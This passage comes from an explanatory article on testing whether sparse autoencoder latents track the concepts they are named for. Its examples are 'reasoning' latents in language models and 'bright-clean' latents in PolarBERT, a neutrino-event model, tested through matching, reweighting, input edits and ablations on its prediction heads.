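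In the invented example, 800 of the 1,000 clean events and 200 of the 1,000 auxiliary-dominated events are bright. Planing would give each bright clean event a weight of 0.625 and each dim one a weight of 2.5, and would reverse these weights for auxiliary-dominated events. Bright and dim events would then have equal total weight in both classes. A classifier that used only brightness would be right 80 percent of the time before planing and 50 percent afterwards.

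Training a classifier on planed data tests what a classifier can learn from the data, not what an existing latent tracks. If a classifier trained on planed neutrino events still separated the two classes well, that would show that the events contain information about cleanliness beyond brightness, but latent 640 might use none of it. If the classifier failed, we still wouldn't know what latent 640 tracks, because retraining produces a different network. Retraining PolarBERT itself on planed events would have the same problem, because the new model would need a new dictionary, which would not contain latent 640.

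We can also use the weights without retraining, by computing a weighted AUROC for the existing latent. This gives 0.50 for latent A and 0.70 for both C and D, the same values as a matched sample with equal numbers of bright and dim events. The weighted score also has the same weakness as a pooled matched score, because it still compares bright events with dim ones.

Unlike matching, reweighting keeps every event, but unequal weights make the sample less informative. In the example, the 1,000 weighted clean events are about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. If only 20 of the clean events were dim, each of those would need a weight of 25, and the whole class would be about as informative as 78 equally weighted events. If none were dim, no weights could correct the imbalance, so planing needs overlap in brightness as much as matching does.

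Planing may be more useful for training the autoencoder. In the toy experiments described earlier, correlated features became mixed when too few latents were active. Training a second dictionary on PolarBERT's activations for planed events would weaken the correlation between cleanliness and brightness in the training data without changing PolarBERT. If separate "clean" and "bright" latents then appeared, the autoencoder probably caused the mixture in the original dictionary.

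### Inserting words into text

Researchers can also change the input and see whether the latent's activation changes. This breaks the correlation because the edited input can combine properties that rarely occur together in the data.

In language models, some latents activate more on text that contains step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and researchers have named them "reasoning" latents. But such text also contains many words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a latent that detects one of these words would activate more on it too. Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026) tested whether these latents detect reasoning or only such words.

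They compared reasoning text, mostly worked solutions to difficult mathematics problems and answers to general questions, with ordinary web text. For each latent, they took the highest activation in each 64-token passage (tokens are words and word fragments). They ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages for the two kinds of text divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100 as candidates.

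For each candidate latent, they found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted some into web text as three single tokens, two two-token phrases or one three-token phrase. They also inserted tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They then computed Cohen's $d$ between the edited and unedited texts and classified each latent by its strongest response. The last column below converts $d$ into an approximate AUROC for separating edited from unedited text, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

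| Class | Cohen's $d$ | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | above 0.71 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | below 0.56 |

According to the abstract, 45 to 90 percent of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens across 22 configurations of model, layer and data set, but this range fits only the 14 configurations in the main experiments. The figure was 43 percent in two configurations with older models, and 95 and 96 percent in two that ranked the candidates by other measures.

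The range also includes weak responses, with AUROCs as low as 0.56. Large effects appeared in 23 to 66 percent of the candidates in the main experiments, but in only 1 to 8 percent in the two older Gemma 2 models.

In the main experiments, the average effect of inserting tokens ranged from 0.52 to 1.47, while the average difference between real reasoning text and web text ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. Inserting a few selected tokens could therefore raise these latents about as much as actual reasoning did, which makes the label "reasoning" hard to justify.

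One objection to this kind of test is that a model that reads "therefore" in the middle of a web page might briefly represent the text as an argument, in which case a true reasoning latent could correctly activate. The edit also uses the tokens that most strongly activate each latent, which makes a response more likely. These points could explain a small effect, but they are less convincing as explanations of a large one.

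#### Paraphrases and counterexamples

The latents that did not respond to inserted tokens could still track a style of writing. Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what pattern each latent detected and then write two types of counterexample:

- Text without reasoning that contained the suspected pattern. It counted if it activated the latent to more than half of its highest value on the original reasoning samples.
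- Paraphrases of the reasoning samples that kept the logic and changed the wording. They counted if the activation fell below 5 percent of that highest value.

The model had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three of each. None of the 248 latents tested in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

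The paraphrase test can reveal a latent that misses the concept, which inserting words cannot do. But it is much stricter than an AUROC threshold. A latent that was right 95 percent of the time could still fail, because a determined search would probably find three mistakes. Latent 640 might also fail, since it may not activate on almost a fifth of clean events. Every latent failed, so the results do not show whether the procedure would pass a true reasoning latent if one existed.

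#### The sparsity theorem

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why sparse autoencoders might prefer words to reasoning. They model the activation vector for a piece of reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is spread at random over the other $k-1$ directions and has an average squared length of about 1. The dictionary contains all $k$ directions exactly, so any loss must come from the sparsity penalty.

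With the older type of penalty, of strength $\lambda$, the best sparse code shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is a single large coordinate, so it survives. The variable part consists of many small coordinates, each with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and most of them disappear once $k$ is large. The theorem bounds what is left:

$$E\,\|z_{2:k}\|^2 \le b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

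For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The cue keeps 0.75 of its strength for any $k$. The variable part keeps about 42 percent of its squared length if it is spread over four directions, but only about 0.2 percent if it is spread over 100 (the bound allows up to 1.4 percent).

The theorem assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts share. If a network also had one stable direction for "this is reasoning", the sparse code would keep that direction despite the penalty, just as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore explains why a sparse code would lose a concept with no fixed direction, but it doesn't show whether reasoning is such a concept. Ma and colleagues describe the analysis as motivation for their experiments and note that it covers the best sparse code for a given dictionary, not the training process.

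They prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep the $K$ largest scores. The surviving share of the variable part is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\,\bigl(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\bigr)$$

With 16 active latents and 1,000 directions, the bound is about 28 percent. PolarBERT's summary vector has only 256 entries, which allows at most 255 such directions and raises the bound to about 91 percent. BatchTopK differs slightly because the number of active latents varies between events, but we can clearly learn little from the theorem about a dictionary as small as the one in the neutrino study. Correlation between features is a more likely cause of mixed latents there.

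The researchers acknowledge that the experiments have limits. They tested individual latents, chosen because their activation differed between two sets of texts. The results don't rule out that a latent responds to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that the model represents reasoning across many latents or in a nonlinear form.

### Keeping the reasoning and removing the words

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, suggests that the result may depend on what the autoencoder is trained on. Most sparse autoencoders for language models reconstruct the activations at one token at a time, which favours information about individual words. Wang, Yang and colleagues instead averaged the activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained autoencoders on the averages. They compared these with two token-level types, BatchTopK and a variant called Temporal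 that encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar codes.

They looked for latents that detect five types of reasoning, including planning, cause and effect, and backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after hitting an obstacle. For each type, they used 400 passages to choose one latent per dictionary and kept 100 for testing. They set each latent's detection threshold so that it fired on at most 5 percent of ordinary documents. A language model then wrote two new versions of every test passage:

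- The cue-free version kept the reasoning but avoided the usual words. A hiker might find a bridge washed out and take the valley path, without any "wait" or "actually".
- The cue-only version kept the words but dropped the reasoning, as when someone asks a visitor to wait in the hall.

This method works like the matched comparison, with words as the nuisance variable, except that the researchers create the missing combinations instead of searching for them.

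The passage-level latent for backtracking detected 66 percent of the cue-free passages, while the token-level latents detected fewer than 5 percent. With 100 passages, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Temporal dictionary had the highest detection rate on the original passages, which contained the usual cue words. This is consistent with the view that token-level latents rely on those words.

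However, the comparison favors the passage-level latents. The cue-free passages excluded the words that had activated the token-level latents, and the cue-only passages deliberately included them, but no passages were designed to expose weaknesses in the passage-level latents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is built around the token-level baselines, and argue that it reflects the practical task of finding reasoning without obvious cues. A fairer comparison would remove each latent's triggers in turn. All the passages also came from a language model, which may express backtracking in a limited number of ways.

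The study's summary score averages the detection rate on cue-free passages and the rejection rate on cue-only ones. For an on/off latent, this equals the AUROC for separating the two versions, so chance is 50 percent, which is also what a latent that never fires would score. BatchTopK scored 46.6 percent and Temporal 25.9 percent, both below chance. Three dictionaries that learned both to reconstruct a passage and to predict its neighbour scored between 59.2 and 64.0 percent, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

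Part of the difference between dictionaries may also come from how their latents are scored. When the researchers averaged the token-level codes over passages and reset the thresholds, the BatchTopK latent for backtracking had a detection rate 31 percentage points lower on the original passages and a rejection rate 24 points higher on the cue-only ones.

These results are largely compatible with those of Ma and colleagues. Both studies found that token-level latents follow words closely. The passage-level latent missed 34 percent of cue-free backtracking, so it might well fail a test in which three missed paraphrases are enough to fail. Its detection of the other 66 percent is evidence of a partial association with the reasoning itself, which the stricter test was not designed to measure.

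### Editing neutrino events

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues edited simulated events in a similar way and passed them through PolarBERT and the autoencoder again. Each edit changed a different combination of properties.

| Edit | Total charge | Number of pulses | Auxiliary fraction | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add artificial auxiliary pulses | rises | rises | rises | latent 195 rises, latent 640 falls |
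| Remove pulses at random | falls | falls | about the same | latents 640 and 973 fall |
| Rescale all charges | changes | same | same | latent 973 follows the scale |

Adding auxiliary pulses is the most informative of these for the label "clean". In the natural data, events with more auxiliary pulses are dimmer, so a fall in latent 640 could be a response to either property. In the edited events, the extra pulses add charge, so a latent that simply increased with brightness would rise, but latent 640 falls. This is evidence against a pure brightness explanation, and it doesn't depend on the matching on pulse counts, which was probably poor.

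How much the edit shows about clean events depends on whether the researchers added the new pulses before or after the usual selection. By the earlier estimate, a typical clean event has room for at most six auxiliary pulses in PolarBERT's input, too few to stop it counting as clean. If the researchers added the pulses before selection, the response would therefore come mainly from events with more free places.

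Removing pulses at random lowers latent 640's activation but leaves the auxiliary fraction roughly unchanged, which supports the "bright" half of the latent's name. This test cannot separate brightness from the number of pulses, because both fall together. Rescaling the charges could separate them, because it changes brightness and nothing else in the table. The study reports the result of rescaling only for latent 973.

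Across events, latent 973 barely predicts total charge, yet it follows the charge scale when an edit makes the same event brighter or dimmer. Comparing an event with its edited copy holds direction, depth and shape fixed, which reveals a dependence that differences in those properties normally hide. A response to an edit therefore shows that a latent is sensitive to a property, but not that its activation is a good measure of that property across events.

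The study gives the direction of each response but not its size, so we can't tell whether latent 640 fell by 2 percent or 80 percent. The edited events may also be unusual inputs for PolarBERT, which could explain some of the response. When a real event is twice as bright, its light usually reaches more sensors, but rescaling doubles every charge without changing which sensors detect light.

A gentler edit would flip the auxiliary flag on some existing pulses. The flag is part of PolarBERT's input, so this would change the auxiliary fraction without changing any pulse's charge, time or sensor. If latent 640's activation fell steadily as more flags were switched on, neither total charge nor pulse count could be the reason.

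## What a pass or a failure implies about physical structure, correlation and use

Latent 640 separates bright clean events from dim clean ones. From this and related results, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that some response profiles are "real physical structures", while others come from correlations between observables. This is a stronger claim than labeling a latent, and it depends on what else differs between the bright and dim events.

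### Does latent 640 track brightness?

The argument runs as follows:

1. Among clean events, latent 640 has higher activations on bright events than on dim ones (AUROC 0.821).
2. The bright and dim groups differ in nothing else that the latent could follow.
3. Therefore, the latent tracks brightness.

The first premise is well supported. In defence of the second, the researchers write that the groups "differ only in their total-charge selection". The rule that defines the groups uses only total charge, but the events in them also differ in other ways, just as people grouped by height alone would also differ in weight.

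The charge recorded in an event depends on several properties, including the energy deposited, the distance to the sensors and the type of interaction. Aartsen, Abbasi and colleagues (2013) explain in *Energy Reconstruction Methods in the IceCube Neutrino Telescope* that a particle shower emits light in proportion to the energy it deposits. Distant sensors record less of this light. In their approximation for a point-like shower in typical ice, the light falls roughly as $e^{-r/28}/r$ beyond the first few tens of metres, with $r$ in metres, so a sensor 100 metres away receives about a twelfth of the light that reaches one at 50 metres. At 10 TeV, light-producing particles typically receive about 95 percent of the neutrino's energy in a charged-current interaction but only about 30 percent in a neutral-current one, where an outgoing neutrino carries off the rest.

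Bright clean events therefore probably have more energy, occur closer to the sensors and trigger more of them. PolarBERT could use the pulses it receives to compute the number of sensors hit, the charge per sensor or the spread of the light in time.

A fairly loose correlation with charge would be enough to explain the score. Suppose a latent follows only the number of sensors hit, and that this number and the charge are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, perhaps after taking logarithms. If we split the clean events at the median charge, the latent's AUROC is

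$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This reaches 0.821 when $\rho$ is about 0.68. The study leaves a gap between its bright and dim groups, which would lower the required correlation further.

Another possibility is that latent 640 responds to concentrated light rather than to a large total. In the event that activates it most strongly, only 12 sensors recorded light, at about 33 photoelectrons each. One event is weak evidence, but the idea is easy to test by comparing clean events that have the same total charge spread over few or many sensors. The study's matching on five variables doesn't test it, because it pairs clean events with auxiliary-dominated ones, not bright clean events with dim clean ones.

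The strongest supported conclusion is that, among simulated clean events, latent 640 rises with charge or with something closely tied to charge. "Bright" is a reasonable short name for such a latent, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the latent measures the neutrino's energy.

### Physical structure or correlation

Distinguishing physical structure from correlation makes most sense for a single response profile, such as a latent's mean activation plotted against charge. If the curve rises across all events and also within the clean class, differences between the classes cannot fully explain the rise. If the curve rises across all events but is flat within each class, those differences probably produced the rise.

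None of the latents that separate events by auxiliary fraction passed the brightness test within the auxiliary-dominated class, so their charge profiles may be a by-product of their response to auxiliary pulses.

A correlation can also have a physical cause. Noisy events are usually dim because of how the detector works, so a latent that follows this relationship reflects a real property of the detector, even if neither "clean" nor "bright" is the right name for it.

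Even a correct label directly describes only the model. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a mechanism found in a model is only a source of hypotheses about the world, because the model may compute its answers differently from the process that generated its data. Testing such a hypothesis takes independent evidence, such as new data or measurements.

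Bukhari and colleagues note that each neutrino event was simulated with its own assumptions about how the ice scatters and absorbs light, which makes it less likely that a latent depends on one model of the ice. A latent could still depend on an error common to all the simulations. Repeating the brightness test on recorded events would be a good check for this.

### What a failure rules out

A failed test is evidence against only one label for one latent in one layer's dictionary. Latent 946, for example, lost the label "clean" because its AUROC fell from 0.601 to 0.510 after matching. But its enrichment for clean events is 15.2, about the same as latent 640's. Latent 946 fires on only 1.4 percent of events, and it may detect an unusual kind of clean event that has no auxiliary-dominated counterpart of similar charge. If so, matching would have removed the events that activate it.

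Even if every latent fails, the model may still contain the information. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues looked for latents that distinguish tracks, the long trails of light that muons tend to leave, from cascades, the compact showers that other interactions produce. The public data do not label events as tracks or cascades, so the researchers computed substitutes from the pulses, such as how long the light lasts and how closely the pulses follow a line. No single latent passed the tests.

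They then trained linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of many numbers. The table gives the results for four properties at layer 8. $R^2$ is the share of a property's variance that the probe predicts on new events.

| Property | $R^2$ from the 256-number summary | $R^2$ from all latents | $R^2$ from the best single latent | Latents needed for 90% of the all-latent $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
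| Duration of the light | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of charge | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |
| Linearity | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |

The study's main text gives a range of 0.46 to 0.65 for the probes' $R^2$, which does not quite match the two highest values in the table. Either way, the summary contains a good deal of information about an event's shape, and most of it is spread over tens or hundreds of latents. The counts in the last column are upper limits, because the selection method adds latents one at a time and may miss a smaller set that works as well.

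Some information about the concentration of charge seems to be missing from the dictionary altogether. Because the decoder is linear, a probe on the latents can match any probe on the reconstructed summary. The drop from 0.60 to 0.51 suggests that some of this information is in the 0.6 percent of variance that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. High explained variance does not guarantee that a dictionary preserves every property equally well.

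Brightness can also confound the probes. A bright event may last longer or spread over more sensors, so a probe can predict an event's shape partly from its brightness. These $R^2$ values do not correct for that. They show that the summary contains information that predicts shape, but not that PolarBERT represents shape separately from brightness.

### Latent 640 and the direction head

A model might not use the information in a latent. *Use and usability* (2026), a study of how several disciplines understand representation, points out that an internal state can contain decodable, task-relevant information without affecting the system's behaviour.

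PolarBERT's direction head is the small network that predicts a direction from the event summary. To test whether the head depends on a latent, the researchers set that latent to zero, rebuilt the summary with the decoder and passed the result to the head. For latent $j$, this subtracts only $z_j d_j$ from the reconstruction. The summary is the head's only input, so no other part of PolarBERT can supply what was removed.

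Removing latent 640 raised the direction head's average error by 0.034 degrees. By comparison, replacing the whole summary with its average changed the predicted direction by 56.4 degrees, and rebuilding the summary with the autoencoder changed the predicted direction by 0.65 degrees.

Removing any latent disturbs the summary a little, so the researchers compared each removal with 20 control removals of latents, or sets of latents, that fire about equally often. Removing the controls for latent 640 raised the error by 0.024 degrees, almost as much as removing the latent itself. A latent counts as causal for the direction head only if it meets three conditions:

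- Removing it raises the error on the target class by at least 0.05 degrees.
- This increase is at least two standard deviations above the average for the controls.
- The difference between its effects on the target and contrast classes is also at least two standard deviations above the controls' average.

The head might respond to changes in latent 640 even if it doesn't need the latent. To test this, the researchers gave dim clean events the latent's values from bright ones, and vice versa. As controls, they wrote the same values into other latents. Writing bright values into dim events raised the error by 0.115 degrees, but the controls had nearly the same effect. Writing dim values into bright events raised it by only 0.016 degrees. Giving auxiliary-dominated events the values from clean events also had no effect beyond that of the controls.

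These numbers measure changes in average error, which can be much smaller than how far the predictions move. The brightest fifth of events has a median error of about 20 degrees. If a removal moved the predictions for such events by 1.7 degrees in random directions, the average error would rise by about 0.035 degrees, because movements towards and away from the true direction mostly cancel. Even so, 1.7 degrees is small compared with 56.4. The average angle between the old and new predictions would measure the movement more directly.

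The head also does not seem to get the same information from other latents in the clean family. Removing all 194 latents in that family lowered the error by 0.020 degrees, while removing control sets of the same size typically raised it by 7.7 degrees. In one of the other three dictionaries, however, removing the clean family changed the output by about 10 degrees, which the researchers attribute to a latent in that family that is important for reconstruction but does not track cleanliness.

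The controls are less useful for some of the small sets. A few control sets raised the error a lot, which pushed the average increase for control pairs to 0.84 degrees, with a wide spread. Judging by the reported scores, a pair would have needed to raise the error by nearly 6 degrees to stand out. Removing latents 640 and 1006 together raised it by 0.033 degrees, so the evidence against that pair is the small size of its effect, not the comparison with controls.

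Four more dictionaries were trained to preserve the head's output. Two were trained only for that, and none of their latents separated clean events much better than chance. The other two also had to reconstruct the summary, and each contained a bright-clean latent with an AUROC of about 0.87. Removing that latent did not affect the head, and none of the latents that did affect the head passed the tests for any named concept. The null result is therefore unlikely to be due to how the reference dictionary was trained.

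PolarBERT probably contains this unused information because its first phase of training required it to predict total charge. A linear probe recovered the charge with an $R^2$ of 0.997 before training on direction and 0.960 afterwards, so most of the charge information remained.

### An uncertainty head that uses latent 640

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same frozen summary to predict the size of the direction head's error. This task should depend much more on whether an event is bright and clean. The table compares how the same removals affect the two heads.

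| Latents removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | +0.034° | +0.31 |
| 640 and 1006 | +0.033° | +0.32 |
| Clean family (194 latents) | −0.020° | +0.78 |
| 195 | +0.004° | −0.059 |
| Auxiliary family (135 latents) | −0.008° | −0.085 |

The uncertainty head predicts $\ln(1+\Delta\psi)$, where $\Delta\psi$ is the angular error in degrees. Removing latent 640 adds 0.31 to this prediction, which multiplies $1+\Delta\psi$ by $e^{0.31}$, or about 1.36. A predicted error of 3 degrees therefore becomes about 4.5 degrees, and 10 degrees becomes about 14. The increase makes sense because removing the latent takes away a sign that the event is easy to reconstruct.

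The 0.31 figure is probably an average over clean events only. Latent 640 fires on 13.9 percent of all events, so an average of 0.31 over the whole sample would require a shift of about 2.2 wherever it fires, which would multiply one plus the predicted error by nine.

The controls here match the latent's firing rate over all events, which makes them too weak if the test uses clean events. Latent 640 fires on at least 82 percent of clean events, but a control latent unrelated to cleanliness would fire on only about 14 percent, so removing it would leave most clean events unchanged. A fairer control would fire as often as latent 640 on clean events and contribute a similar amount to the summary. The weak controls make the null result for the direction head more convincing, because latent 640 barely stood out even against them.

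The effect on the uncertainty head appeared in all four dictionaries, with shifts between 0.19 and 0.61. The largest shift came from latent 947, which separates the classes almost perfectly, and the smallest came from latent 754, which has the lowest AUROC of the four. This suggests that the head depends more on a single latent when that latent contains more of the information about cleanliness, but four dictionaries are too few to be sure.

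Latent 195 has a much weaker effect than latent 640. Removing it lowers one plus the predicted error by about 6 percent, the expected direction for a latent that tracks auxiliary activity. In the two other dictionaries with a similar latent, the shifts were −0.011 and −0.015, both smaller in magnitude than the study's threshold of 0.02. Removing the whole auxiliary family produced similar shifts in all four dictionaries, between −0.085 and −0.093. Latent 195 has a higher matched AUROC than latent 640, so how well a latent tracks its concept is a poor guide to how much a head uses that latent.

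These removals do not show which part of "bright-clean" the uncertainty head uses. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. It would help to swap the latent's values between bright and dim clean events, as the researchers did for the direction head. If the predicted error followed the swapped values, the head would probably be using the latent's link with brightness.

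Much of the information the uncertainty head uses has no validated name. The head achieves an AUROC of 0.925 at separating the quarter of events with the largest errors from the quarter with the smallest. A classifier given only pulse count, total charge, the two auxiliary fractions and zenith achieves 0.787.

### A useful latent without a label

Latent 973 failed as a measure of brightness, with an AUROC of 0.532 for separating high-charge events from low-charge ones. Yet removing it raised the direction head's error by 15.0 degrees on bright-clean events and 10.9 degrees on dim-clean events. Removing similar latents in the other three dictionaries also had large effects.

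When the researchers multiplied latent 973's activation by different factors, the error was lowest at the natural value and rose on both sides. They conclude that the direction head does not treat a higher activation as "more brightness", and that the latent instead supports a well-formed summary. The result does show that higher activations do not always improve reconstruction. But the error rises whichever way a prediction moves away from the true direction, so a head that used the latent to shift its predicted azimuth, for example, could produce the same pattern. Plotting the predicted direction against the scaling factor would be more informative.

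In the uncertainty head, rescaling latent 973 moved the predicted error steadily in one direction. That result replicated in three of the four dictionaries. In the fourth, two latents seemed to share the role, and rescaling both together restored the steady response. The researchers tried the joint rescaling only after seeing the first result, so it is weaker evidence.

It is also hard to tell how unusual latent 973 is, because it fires on 40.6 percent of events and the control pool excludes latents that fire on more than 30 percent. Other latents that fire as often might cause similar damage when removed.

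Researchers have found the same separation between tracking and use in other models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. The count was easy to decode from the final layer's object tokens, but replacing those tokens did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the object tokens, yet replacing them changed the answer. Latents 640 and 973 differ in much the same way when tested with the direction head. In language models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that latents that capture patterns in the input rarely also have a clear effect on the output.

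Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), using a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They removed latents that aligned with the probe and that the model's true-or-false answer was also sensitive to. This flipped up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing the same number of latents that aligned only with the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random latents flipped 1 percent. When they chose the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12, 8.5 and 1 percent, so the gap between the first two groups is smaller than the first results suggest. Some of that gap is expected because the researchers chose the first group partly for its influence on the answer.
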